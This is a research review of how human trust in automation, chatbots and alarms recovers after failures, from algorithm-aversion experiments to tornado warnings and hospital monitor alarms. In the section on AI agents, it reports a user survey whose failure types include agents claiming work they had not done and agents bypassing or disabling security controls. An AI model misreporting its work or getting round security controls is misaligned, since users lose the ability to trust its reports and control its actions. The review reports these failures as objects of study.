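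A few experiments offer evidence on single premises. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants estimated how likely something was, saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise their estimate. (DGP stands for data-generating process, the unknown process behind the recommendations.) Sometimes the AI contradicted a participant's firm belief and hardly changed it, which the participant probably saw as the AI's mistake. On the next task, participants revised their estimate in only 10.7 per cent of cases, compared with 22.0 per cent at other times.

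After the researchers allowed for differences between participants, rounds and recommendations, AI use was only 0.7 percentage points lower following an apparent mistake, a gap that could easily be chance. People did still move slightly less towards the next recommendation. In the unadjusted data, they used the AI half as much after an apparent mistake, but most of that gap probably came from participants who seldom revised their estimates anyway, and who therefore also produced many of the apparent mistakes. Anyone looking for disuse in records of how people use AI could likewise mistake such habits for a reaction to the AI's mistakes.

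TWI Kreuzlingen's *trust in interactions with ai systems* summarises an economics experiment in which people could let an algorithm choose between lotteries for them. From round to round, they mostly stuck to their decision to use it or not, so those who had decided against it tended to stay away. After winning nothing, people were more likely to abandon an algorithm that tried to imitate their own preferences, but not one that maximised expected winnings. A good choice can still win nothing through bad luck, so at least some people left for a poor reason. The tendency to stay away fits the hot stove effect, but people with a settled dislike of delegating would also stay away.

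Outside automation, the evidence is stronger but not uniform. Denrell considers the experimental support good for individual learners, and cites work by Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning on why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. People who trust a cheat soon find out, but those who refuse to trust a stranger never learn that the stranger would have been honest. Someone who has switched off a machine is in a similar position to those who refuse.

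Other experiments have given people a false impression at the start and then let them explore. In the first experiment of *The road not taken*, about 300 people wrongly came to believe that the option they saw most often went with the most frequent outcome. The researchers expected one group to keep choosing unevenly and so preserve its mistake, but its choices evened out. After a period of free sampling, neither group showed a significant bias.

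*On the role of exploitation and exploration strategies* reports the opposite result. An initial preference for the more frequent option persisted through a phase without rewards, when participants gave up nothing by exploring, and was still significant, though smaller, in a later phase with rewards. People can therefore keep a mistaken belief even after a period when they could test it without losing rewards. Both experiments studied mistaken preferences rather than frightening failures, and people who have just seen a car leave its lane may be less inclined to explore.

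### Recovery curves from people who could not leave

Most of the recovery curves in automation research come from people who had little choice about continuing to use the automation, so they got the experience that a user who stops would miss.

If the system fails on the bookkeeper's first use, her estimate falls to 75 per cent. Five correct answers would then raise it to 14 out of 17, slightly above where it was before the failure. An experimenter who made her carry on would therefore report full recovery within five uses. At her own desk, she would have stopped after the failure, and her estimate would have stayed at 75 per cent. The experimenter's curve would correctly describe what she learns from further use, but it would overstate how far her trust recovers when she is free to stop.

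How much forced use overstates recovery depends on how many people would otherwise have stopped using the system. If the aid had first failed on her tenth use, her estimate would still have been 86 per cent, and she would have carried on without being made to. Recovery would then look the same whether use was forced or free. The two should differ most when the failure comes early, when people are confident in their own skill and when switching the system off is easy. Ebinger and colleagues' early group, whose car swerved after two minutes in what they believed was a new version, met at least the first and last of these conditions.

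Some experiments let participants partly avoid the automation. Lee and Moray's operators could run the pumps by hand, and drivers in several simulators could take back control. The curves from these experiments may already include some of the hot stove effect, although participants still had to finish the session and usually met the automation again within minutes. The same may be true of experiments in which people could ignore the aid's answers, if the Dalhousie lab is right about inattention. For systems that people must use at work, forced exposure is realistic, and the laboratory curve may be a fair guide.

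Surveys of people who use a product voluntarily have a related problem, because they leave out those who stopped using it. In the invoice example, long-term users would estimate the aid's reliability at about 90 per cent, while the average estimate among everyone who had tried it would be about 85. A maker who surveyed only current users could conclude that early failures had done no lasting harm, even though more than a third of the people who tried the aid had stopped using it.

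## Lasting avoidance after one bad experience

After a system fails, people can avoid it in several ways. A driver whose lane-keeping system has swerved might refuse to use it on the next trip and go back to it the day after. She might keep using it, but only on empty motorways. She might switch it off in the car's settings and leave it off until she changes her mind, or she might never use it again. She will still see the system working if she only skips a trip or uses it less, but not if she leaves it off, and then she has little reason to think better of it.

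Most experiments measure only whether people refuse the next offer, because the session ends soon afterwards. Researchers also can't confirm that someone will never return, because they can observe only that she hasn't returned so far.

### Choosing an algorithm after seeing it err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) prompted much of the interest in this kind of avoidance. In five experiments, people chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers for a business school and forecast the percentile at which past applicants had ranked among their classmates. One group saw the model's forecasts for 15 applicants along with the true results, a second made 15 forecasts of their own and learned the results, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage.

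Everyone then chose either the model's forecasts or their own for all of the next ten applicants. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned $1.

People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same in two experiments on ranking US states by number of airline passengers (410 and 1,036 people), and in another where people chose between the model and another participant (354 people). Seeing a person's mistakes did not make people significantly less likely to choose the person, although those mistakes were larger on average than the model's.

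Across the five experiments, 610 of the 741 people who saw both forecasters saw the model do better. Even these people chose the model less often than people who had not seen it perform. However, the difference could have been due to chance in one of the four experiments that allowed this comparison.

The effect was not always large. In the biggest experiment, among people who expected the model to make more perfect predictions than they would, 63 per cent of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55 per cent of those who had.

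The accuracy estimates in the first experiment show that people had not become too pessimistic about the model. The last row of the table is based on the bonuses each choice would have earned.

| Share of forecasts within five percentiles | Model | Participants themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate by people who had seen neither | 47% | 37% |
| Estimate by people who had seen both | 37% | 32% |
| Actual | 18% | 14% |

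People who had seen the model perform were right to lower their estimate of its accuracy, which was still about twice the true figure. On average, they also still thought the model was slightly more accurate than they were. Yet in these experiments, most of them bet on the human, as did most people who were equally confident in both forecasters. So something besides low confidence kept them from choosing the model, although it would have earned them an average of only 40 cents more over ten forecasts.

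These well-known experiments offer only limited evidence about a single bad experience. Participants saw 10 or 15 forecasts, most of them wrong by some amount, so they reacted to a whole record rather than to one failure in a good run. After choosing, they saw no more results until the end and could not change their choice. The experiments therefore show that people refuse an imperfect algorithm when they have to choose, but not how long they would keep refusing it.

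### One piece of bad advice

Andrew Prahl and Lyn Van Swol came closer to testing a single failure. Their participants made 14 forecasts for scheduling hospital operating rooms, an unfamiliar task. They received advice from either "an advanced computer system" or a person experienced in managing operating rooms, and the advice for the seventh forecast was bad.

According to a conference announcement, *Humans less likely to return to an automated advisor* (2016), participants then "rapidly abandoned" the computer and did not use its advice on later trials, but were much more forgiving of the human adviser. If they really didn't use the computer's advice for the remaining seven trials, that would contrast sharply with Lee and Moray's pasteurisation plant, where the fitted equation implies that trust recovers most of its loss within about four trials.

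In *Understanding algorithm aversion*, Prahl and Van Swol (2017) report that people's use of advice fell significantly more after bad advice from automation than after bad advice from a human. They found no general preference for human advice.

A larger fall in the use of advice does not necessarily mean that people have stopped using it. Researchers in this field usually measure use by how far people move from their own first estimate towards the adviser's. Average use would halve if half the participants ignored the computer completely, but it would also halve if all of them kept using its advice and gave it half as much weight.

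A later experiment suggests that the reaction depends on what the automation replaced. In Prahl (2018), *Mortal Versus Machine*, participants made ten forecasts with one adviser and ten with another. At first, they used an automated adviser more if it had replaced a human than if it had replaced other automation. But after bad advice, they used it less if it had replaced a human.

Prahl's explanation is that people expect a machine to be consistent and a person to make mistakes, and that this contrast is sharper for someone who has just worked with a person. When an office replaces a colleague with software, staff may therefore use it eagerly at first and then much less after its first serious error.

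Expectancy violations theory, which Prahl draws on, also gives a reason to doubt that one failure is usually enough to cause lasting avoidance. In earlier research on communication between people, a first disappointment could leave someone only uncertain about the other person, while a second confirmed a bad opinion and changed their behaviour. If people respond to machines the same way, the next few uses should matter more than the first failure.

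### Does further experience bring people back?

In Violette and colleagues' robot-arm experiment, nearly everyone chose the robot over a coin toss after two later successes, including most of those who had first watched it fail. But participants saw the robot's next attempt whatever they had bet. Someone who puts a real product away does not see how it performs the next time.

More experience might have restored less trust among Dietvorst and colleagues' participants than in the robot study, because the forecasting model would have kept missing by about 23 percentiles on average. Errors of that size were normal for the model, whereas the robot failed once and then did the job properly. Participants who had rejected the model for being imperfect could have returned to it only by accepting that a forecaster can miss often and still be the better choice. Most had not learned this from 15 forecasts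 with feedback. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting experiment, the AI also kept making mistakes, and bets stayed low for 45 questions.

Later successes can give people a reason to stop avoiding a system that broke down. But if a system makes errors even when it is working normally, people need to compare it with the alternative to judge whether avoiding it makes sense, and they can't do that by watching the system alone.

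Not everyone stops using automation after it makes an error. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, cite a 1999 experiment by Dijkstra in which people still preferred a computer's answers after seeing it err. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, report that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts. But giving people this control changes the design, so if they return after getting it, trust has not recovered on its own.

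### Using a generative tool less

Errors by current AI tools seem to reduce use gradually. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, published in April 2026, 577 Americans watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. They then stated the most they would pay to use it on new diagrams, where each success would earn them 50 cents. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had offered at least that much paid it and used the tool.

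The right-hand column shows what each use would earn on average, before subtracting its price, if the tool kept succeeding at the rate people had just seen.

| Errors in ten diagrams | Average bid | Average reward per use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27¢ | 45¢ |
| 3 | 24¢ | 35¢ |
| 5 | 21¢ | 25¢ |

Four extra errors reduced the value of using the tool by 20 cents, but reduced bids by only 6 cents. If prices were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 50 cents, people would have cut back on the tool without abandoning it, using it on 54 per cent of tasks after one error and 42 per cent after five.

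After one error, participants bid well below the tool's apparent value, but this is weak evidence that the error made them avoid it. They had to write the prompts themselves and may have doubted they could do it well, and many people bid cautiously when they might lose money. Every participant had seen at least one error, so the experiment can't show how much the first one mattered. It also can't show whether trust recovered, because the researchers withheld all results until the end to prevent learning between bids.

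In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) tracked what people did after their experiment ended. They showed 905 parents and expectant parents real conversations in which a parenting chatbot had given useless answers. Some participants saw mistakes a person might plausibly make, such as answering a question about which car seat to buy with advice on where to install one. Others saw equally useless answers that were less related to the question, such as a recommendation for baby food.

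Participants then chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles. After the more understandable mistakes, 49 per cent chose the chatbot, compared with 39 per cent after the stranger ones. Using IP addresses, the researchers found that only about 15 people in the first group (3.3 per cent) and about 6 in the second (1.3 per cent) later used the chatbot.

Experiments that measure only whether people choose a tool can overstate how many will use it. At most about 7 per cent of the people who chose the link in the first group went on to use the chatbot, and about 3 per cent in the second. Some may have used it on another device, which the researchers would have missed. More importantly, few people start using any new website because of a study, so the chatbot's mistakes were probably not why most people stayed away. The experiment shows that the kind of mistake affects whether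 people start using a tool, but it doesn't show whether established users leave.

### People who stay after serious errors

Established users often stay, at least if they feel they gain a lot. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, published in July 2026, describes 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used chatbots daily. The researchers collected diaries, interviewed participants and observed them at home and at work between April and June 2025.

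The woman whose chatbot failed ten hours before a meeting with investors told it, "I just cannot do this with you right now", and made the presentation herself. But she never considered giving up the chatbot. She credited it with helping her to recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult, and one missing presentation was a small matter by comparison.

A German lawyer kept using AI for translation although she found its wrong answers so believable that they were hard to spot. An American medical student received a made-up figure in investment advice and laughed it off.

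These cases suggest that people weigh a failure against everything else the tool does for them. Someone whose general chatbot fails at presentations can still use it for emails, and will keep seeing what it can do. Most older experiments used single-purpose systems, which don't offer that chance. If a parking assistant clips a kerb, the driver can't see it do well at some other task.

But the researchers relied on people's own accounts of these errors and did not compare their chatbot use before and after each error. Someone who says a failure changed nothing may have stopped using the chatbot for important work.

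### Handing work to an AI agent again

AI agents carry out multi-step tasks, such as changing a program's code, with little supervision, so their failures can waste hours of people's work. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked 73 frequent users of agents about 23 kinds of failure, including ignoring instructions, claiming to have done work they had not done, and running for a long time without making progress. Each participant read about five of them, said whether they had experienced each one, and rated how likely they were to delegate similar tasks in future, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely).

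The 73 participants gave 365 ratings, 187 of them about failures they had experienced. They were more willing to delegate again after failures they had experienced than after failures they only imagined. Adjusting for differences between participants and between kinds of failure, the gap was 0.87 points for imagined failures they thought could happen to them and 0.98 points for those they thought would not.

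Participants often responded by changing how they worked with the agent. After discarding an agent's changes and redoing the work by hand, one participant began checking every change instead of relying on the agent's summary. Another set limits on time and attempts, and told the agent not to write code until they had agreed on the scope. Both were willing to delegate again. Changing the agent's instructions was the most common longer-term remedy, making up 36 per cent of those participants described.

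Participants were especially reluctant to delegate again if an agent bypassed or disabled security controls. Their willingness averaged 2.14, about 0.9 points lower than for other failures. But only 5 of the 17 people who rated this failure had experienced it, so the average mostly reflects what people think they would do. Participants were generally less put off by failures they had experienced, so the actual deterrent effect may be weaker.

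The researchers compare this difference to a known pattern in risky choices, in which people give more weight to a risk they read about than to one they learn about from experience. That may partly explain it. People who have dealt with a failure also know how they fixed it, while people who imagine one may picture the worst case.

People may also return to automation because they forget most ordinary failures. Only 36 of the 73 participants could describe a specific failure of this kind before they saw any descriptions, although the descriptions later reminded them of many more.

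The question also asked about delegating to "agents" in general, so a user who had dropped one company's agent in disgust and moved to a competitor's could truthfully answer 5. A study of trust in agents generally would count her as recovered, even though the first company had lost her as a customer.

### The people missing from the sample

Survivor bias could also explain these findings. Both the interviews and the agent survey recruited frequent users, so, like a survey of long-term users in the invoice example, they were unlikely to include people who had given up after a failure.

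Suppose that 100 people start using an agent and 40 of them have a serious failure in the first month. Fifteen of those 40, or 38 per cent, leave for good because of it, and everyone else stays. A researcher who surveys only the 85 remaining users will miss this effect, because all 25 who had a serious failure are still using the agent. The researcher will also underestimate how common serious failures were, finding them among 25 of 85 users (29 per cent) instead of 40 of 100.

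A similar calculation shows that people quitting could account for the whole difference in the agent survey. Suppose willingness to delegate averaged 3.5 for failures people had lived through and 2.6 for imagined ones, which is close to the real difference. If just over a third of those who had lived through such failures had quit, and would have answered 1, including them would lower the first average to 2.6. Nobody knows how many people quit, so the finding is good evidence about people who stayed, but it can't show that living through a failure makes people more willing to delegate.

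Mittal and colleagues chose frequent users because they needed people who could recognise and judge these failures. This suited their main aim of finding out which failures occur, but it makes the answers about future delegation much harder to interpret.

Records of actual use don't rely on people's memories, but they are still subject to survivor bias because they leave out people who have stopped using the system. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 conversations with the chatbot Claude from two weeks in April and May 2026. They found friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, in 49.7 per cent of the conversations. Users actively tried to fix the problem in 78.7 per cent of the conversations with friction, for example by correcting the chatbot or rewording the request.

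This shows persistence within a conversation, but it is weak evidence about whether people come back. The researchers could not see when someone left the chat, and the data excluded anyone who had given up on Claude before late April. Friction also covers much more than failure, including users' own unclear requests.

A random sample of conversations also under-represents people who have cut back without quitting. If two people had the same bad experience in March, and one still has 40 conversations a month while the other now has one, the first will appear about 40 times as often in a large sample from May. The typical conversation will therefore come from someone the failure hardly affected.

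To avoid losing people who stop using a system after it fails, researchers would have to choose participants before the failure and keep counting them after they leave. They could then report what share had used the system again within a day, a week or a month. Anyone still absent at the end would count as not having returned yet.

### Driver assistance that stays off

Switched-off driver assistance raises the same problem, because a count of cars with a feature turned off does not show how long drivers avoid it. Suppose a garage checks 100 cars and finds lane-keeping off in 40. The same 40 owners may have had it off all year, which would be lasting avoidance. But the garage would also find about 40 cars with it off if all 100 owners avoided it temporarily, each switching it off for about five months of the year at different times.

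The count also doesn't include why owners switched the feature off. Some will have done so after a frightening swerve, but others because it tugs at the wheel on narrow roads or because they enjoy steering. To measure avoidance after a failure, researchers would need a dated record for each car of what went wrong and when the driver switched the feature off and back on.

Simulator experiments don't fill this gap. In the ransomware experiment, some drivers took back control, but the automation was available again at the start of the next trip.

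How long a driver avoids a feature can depend as much on the car's settings as on her distrust. If lane-keeping stays off between trips, a driver who turns it off after one swerve may go years without using it or thinking about it again. If it comes back on whenever the car starts, she has to turn it off on every trip, and on days when she forgets, she will see how it steers now.

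## False alarms: how long the cry-wolf effect and alarm fatigue last

Trust in alarms should have a better chance of recovering than trust in most other automation, because alarms sound even when people ignore them, which partly avoids the hot stove effect. If the maker removes most false alarms, people can notice that the alarms they still hear are usually real. Researchers have often measured how false alarms weaken people's responses, but seldom whether those responses recover once false alarms become rarer.

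### Disbelief and overload

In the cry-wolf effect, people respond to an alarm more weakly or slowly because earlier false alarms have made them stop believing it. In alarm fatigue, people are dulled or overloaded by a large number of alarms, whether or not they believe them. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone.

*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) examines conflict alerts, which warn air traffic controllers that two aircraft may come too close. In West African upper airspace, the system gave 315 alerts in 11 months, nearly all of them false. Fewer than one alert a day is unlikely to exhaust controllers, but those who have seen hundreds of false alerts have good reason to doubt the next one.

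A nurse can have alarm fatigue even if she believes every alarm. If her patients' monitors are never wrong but fifteen alarms sound in one hour, she may reach some patients late and not notice one of the quieter tones.

The two problems should also last for different lengths of time. If the hospital halves the number of alarms, much of the nurse's overload should ease on the same shift. Lost belief in the alarms should last until people have seen enough true ones to change their minds. So if the nurse responds faster the day after the cut, the reason is more likely to be relief from overload than recovered trust.

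### Why a good detector gives mostly false alarms

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when the event it detects is rare. Suppose 1 per cent of blood samples contain abnormal cells, and a laboratory machine flags 95 per cent of those samples and 5 per cent of the normal ones.

Of 10,000 samples, 100 are abnormal. The machine flags 95 of these, along with 495 (5 per cent) of the 9,900 normal samples. Only 95 of its 590 flags, or 16 per cent, are true, even though its reliability, the share of all samples it classifies correctly, is 95 per cent.

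Flagging fewer normal samples would raise the share of true flags much more than catching the last five abnormal ones, which would raise it only to 17 per cent.

| Normal samples flagged | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 10 | 91% |

The machine is much more reliable when it doesn't flag a sample than when it does. In the first row, only 5 of the 9,410 unflagged samples are abnormal. A technician is therefore right to doubt the flags but trust the machine when it leaves a sample unflagged.

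Doubting a flag is still not a good reason to ignore it. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports that people in James Bliss's experiments responded to alarms in proportion to how likely they thought the danger was. A technician who did the same, checking a random 16 per cent of the flags, would find only about 15 of the 100 abnormal samples. She would also learn from only one flag in six, so the hot stove effect would partly return.

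### How long should disbelief last?

Suppose the maker improves the machine, so that it flags 1 per cent of normal samples instead of 5. The share of true flags rises from 16 to 49 per cent. But the machine now produces only 194 flags per 10,000 samples instead of 590, so the technician has fewer chances to notice the improvement.

The technician's recovery time depends on how fast she learns and how often the machine flags a sample. In one group in Strickland and colleagues' experiments, people's slower estimate of an adviser's reliability moved about 3 per cent of the way towards each new outcome. If the technician learns at that rate and checks every flag, she needs about 76 flags to close 90 per cent of the gap between her old estimate of the machine's reliability and its new reliability.

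| Workplace | Flags per day after the improvement | Time to see 76 flags |
|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory, 2,000 samples a day | 39 | 2 days |
| Small laboratory, 20 samples a day | 0.4 | About 195 working days |

The rate comes from students classifying ships, so these times are rough. Still, the calculation suggests that how long the cry-wolf effect lasts depends on how often alarms sound. It could disappear within a week on a hospital ward with dozens of alarms a day, but last for decades in a town where a siren sounds twice a year. A single true alarm about something terrible might change people's minds much faster than a correctly flagged blood sample.

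### Waiting for a shock

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied false alarms by making people wait for an electric shock. In some of the experiments in *Cry Wolf* (1984), participants received three successive warnings, A, B and C, over about three minutes. They could protect themselves at any time before the shock was due, and most of those who did acted immediately after Warning A.

Breznitz studied how people respond to a threat after an earlier one has come to nothing, and called the loss of response the false alarm effect. He looked for it both in people's fear and in what they did to protect themselves. He suspected that the relation between the two depended on exactly when people decided to act, so in the next experiment he used instructions to change how long they had to decide.

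People outside the laboratory can also fear an alarm without acting on it immediately. Nautilus, a science magazine, reports on the town of Carnation, where a dam siren has given repeated false alarms. One resident said that if the siren had sounded that day, she would have felt a "rush of panic" but waited to find out whether it was real. She leaves town every Wednesday, when the authorities test the siren. The siren would therefore seem as effective as ever if researchers measured her fear, but not if they measured how soon she left the house.

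*Cry Wolf* has a chapter on restoring the credibility of warnings, but its method is to explain what caused the false alarms, which counts as help. In an unaided recovery, people would have to start believing warnings again because later ones came true. The UCL Warning Research Centre's briefing note *False alarms and near misses* (2023) likewise recommends openness from the agencies that issue warnings. It also reports that warnings with a high share of false alarms become less effective over time at getting people to act in advance. If so, the effect can build up, but that does not show how long it lasts after the warnings improve.

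### What false alarms and misses do

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) compared false alarms with missed events. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range. One group had no help. The others had an aid that said "one" aloud when it detected a failure. Depending on the group, the aid was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses.

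The experiment had 80 trials of 30 seconds each, and half of them contained a real failure. After each trial, the screen flashed green or red to show whether the participant had responded correctly. The last column gives the average response time to real failures that the aid had announced. For the group with no aid, it gives the average on the corresponding trials.

| Aid | True alarms | False alarms | Misses | Response time |
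|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.91 s |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 s |

Misses did not reduce compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds. People whose aid missed four out of five failures responded to its alarms as fast as people with a perfect aid. But they no longer felt safe when it was silent, so they watched the gauge and did worse at the joystick task. When the aid missed a failure, they accepted its silence only 5 per cent of the time.

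People whose aid gave false alarms took four times as long to respond as people with a perfect aid, and longer than people with no aid. They still reported 93 per cent of the failures that the aid correctly announced, so they were mostly checking the gauge before pressing the key rather than ignoring the alarm. Checking was reasonable when 44 per cent of alarms were false, but they also reported a failure after 35 per cent of the false alarms.

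More surprisingly, people whose aid gave false alarms did worse at the joystick task than people with a perfect aid, even on trials when no alarm sounded. Their aid never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable, and often so annoying, that people come to regard the whole aid as error-prone. They also mention that the extra alarms may simply have been distracting. If the first explanation is right, people may have to regain confidence that nothing is wrong when the aid is silent, as well as confidence in its alarms.

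The experiment can't show how long either effect lasts, because no aid ever improved. It also shows little about how the effects begin. Participants with an imperfect aid knew from the start which kind of mistake it would make, so they may have been slow on the first alarm. Each group had only eight people, and the analysis left out one of them for unusually poor performance.

Schuler's dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024), gives better evidence that people adjust to an automated aid as they use it. In one experiment, 125 people each used one of five versions of an aid to search images for threats while also doing a tracking task. They used the feedback after each trial to adjust their responses, which moved closer to a calculated best strategy. In a later experiment, people who knew how likely the aid's alarms and silences were to be right adjusted slightly faster than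 people who had to find out for themselves.

Schuler also combined the results of earlier experiments and found that people more often followed alarms without checking when a larger share of the alarms were true, and checked more often when the aid was worse. In Schuler's own experiments, responses to alarms depended on how often alarms were right, and responses to silence on how often silence was right, with no sign of the spillover that Dixon and colleagues found. That is encouraging for recovery, because if an aid stopped giving false alarms, people would need to regain confidence only in its alarms, not in its silence. But these participants were new to the aid, and someone who has spent a year ignoring an alarm may not adjust to a better one so readily.

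### Controllers who had already acted

Air traffic controllers seem to withstand false alarms well. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) used radar records from five US control facilities to determine whether each of 497 conflict alerts was true, whether an aircraft then changed course and how long this took.

Overall, 47 per cent of the alerts were false. Wickens and colleagues found that facilities with more false alerts did not have more true alerts with a late response or none, as they should have had if controllers had stopped believing the alerts. There was also no link between false alerts and aircraft actually coming too close to each other. Controllers had often dealt with the conflict before the alert sounded.

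This last finding probably explains the others. Watching for conflicts is a controller's main job, so the alerts concern traffic that controllers are already looking at. A controller could have no trust in the alerts and still respond promptly to nearly every true one, because the radar screen shows the same danger. The study is therefore good evidence that false alerts did little harm at these facilities, but weaker evidence that controllers still trusted the alerts. It also compared false-alert rates at only five facilities, which averaged about 50 true alerts each.

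Pilots have other tasks besides watching for traffic. In a cockpit experiment by Wickens and Colcombe, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* (2007), pilots complied less with traffic alerts as false alerts became more common. The cry-wolf effect may be most harmful when people are busy with another task and depend on the alarm to direct their attention.

In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62 per cent of conflict alerts were unnecessary in en-route centres, which handle aircraft between airports. For warnings that an aircraft was too low, the estimate was 91 per cent. Both estimates were based partly on whether and when controllers responded, so they are hard to use as a test of the cry-wolf effect. An alert that a controller wrongly ignored could look like one that needed no response.

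People can also stop an alarm from sounding, and then they cannot learn that it has improved. Before 1997, the US Federal Aviation Administration restricted the low-altitude warning system on Guam to reduce nuisance warnings. The system therefore gave controllers no warning when Korean Air Flight 801 descended into a hill there in August 1997.

### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning nobody confirms a tornado in the warned area while the warning is in effect. Researchers disagree about whether these false alarms make people less likely to take shelter.

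In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings that turn out to be false. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, similar tornadoes killed 12 to 29 per cent more people and injured 14 to 32 per cent more. But they did not observe whether anyone took shelter.

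For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people within a month of a severe storm what they had done. People were less likely to have taken protective action in counties with a higher false-alarm ratio over the previous three years. The researchers estimated that the odds of acting were about 18 per cent lower when the ratio was ten percentage points higher.

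Lim and colleagues found no such effect in surveys of about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States in 2016. In both of their pairs of surveys, people in counties with a higher false-alarm ratio had slightly higher odds of taking action, but the difference could easily be chance. Their figures imply that a ratio ten points higher is unlikely to have lowered the odds by more than about 3 per cent in one pair or 6 per cent in the other. This calculation treats respondents as independent, but neighbours share a county ratio, so the true margins are probably wider. Even so, sampling error alone does not seem to explain the disagreement between the two survey studies.

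Differences in method could explain some of this. Lim and colleagues asked about a past tornado, which some respondents may have remembered poorly. About 30 per cent of their respondents lived in counties where every warning over five years had been false. Counties with many false alarms may also differ from other counties in ways that Trainor, Nagele and their colleagues did not measure.

Most people in these surveys had not noticed how often the warnings were false. Lim and colleagues' respondents estimated that 39 per cent were false, on average, but the actual average in their counties was about 87 per cent. Sixty-five per cent of the people Trainor and colleagues surveyed rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10. The actual ratio of false alarms did not reliably predict people's impressions in either study once the researchers controlled for other factors.

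Lost belief in warnings can't easily explain a false-alarm effect among people who don't know about the false alarms. Perhaps they remember that nothing happened last time but don't think of the warning as false. Trainor and colleagues found that 41 per cent of respondents defined a false alarm as a reasonable warning about something that then turned out differently, while 35 per cent defined it as a warning issued without good reason. Someone who hears that a storm weakened just before reaching the town may see no reason to doubt the next warning.

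Many people also say that false alarms make them more careful. After a false alarm, 58 per cent of Lim and colleagues' respondents expected to be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, but 55 per cent also expected to look for more information before deciding whether to act. The same person can do both, taking the warning seriously but using some of the available time to check it. When people explained why they had taken no action, 1,341 said they had not thought the storm was a threat, and only 459 said they had not believed the alert was accurate.

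### When forecasters gave fewer false alarms

Tornado warnings also come close to a natural test of recovery, because false alarms have become less common. Simmons and Sutter estimate that the fall in the national false-alarm ratio between 1986 and 2004 reduced deaths by 4 to 11 per cent and injuries by 4 to 13 per cent. The ratio fell again after 2012, when forecasters put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* (2017), they required stronger evidence before issuing a warning, so they also missed more tornadoes.

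The estimate of lives saved does not show that trust recovered. Simmons and Sutter worked out how casualties differed between places with high and low false-alarm ratios, then applied that difference to the national decline in the ratio. This assumes that people whose warnings improve will behave like people whose warnings were always better. If there is hysteresis or a lasting loss of trust, the improvement would save fewer lives than the estimate suggests.

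It is also unclear from the data how long people remember false alarms. Simmons and Sutter found similar effects whether they calculated the false-alarm ratio over shorter or longer periods. If a place with many false alarms last year also had many five years ago, its residents could be reacting to the recent false alarms or the older ones.

Recovery would probably be slow, because tornado warnings are rare in any one place. The counties in Lim and colleagues' surveys averaged about 12.6 warnings in five years. The 76 warnings needed at the learning rate in the laboratory example would therefore take about 30 years. If the false-alarm ratio in one of these counties fell from 75 to 65 per cent, residents could expect 3.5 true warnings in every ten instead of 2.5. Ten warnings would take about four years, and chance could easily hide so small a difference.

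They would also have to find out which warnings were true. Trainor and colleagues point out that nobody officially tells the public that a tornado warning was a false alarm, or why. A technician can check a flagged blood sample, but a family in a basement may never learn whether a tornado touched down across the county. No published survey appears to have followed the same households from a period with many false alarms into one with fewer.

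### Hospital monitors and drug warnings

For the 2015 study *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital*, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients. About 87 per cent of alarms in intensive care and 99 per cent on an ordinary ward needed no action. The more of these unneeded alarms a patient's monitor had given in the previous two hours, the longer nurses took to respond to its next alarm.

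The nurses' slower responses could be the cry-wolf effect, because a nurse who has just seen a loose sensor set off the same monitor thirty times has reason to expect another false alarm. They could also come from fatigue, or from a sensible decision to finish with a sicker patient first. Since the researchers counted alarms over only two hours, the slowing may be short-term and end once the sensor is reattached. The researchers did not test this by reducing the alarms and timing the nurses again.

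Clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of the safety warnings they saw when ordering drugs, according to *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, 2006), a review of earlier studies. Many of these warnings are correct but of little use, for example when a doctor already knows that two drugs interact and has chosen the dose to allow for it. A doctor can believe all these warnings and still stop reading them, which is alarm fatigue rather than the cry-wolf effect.

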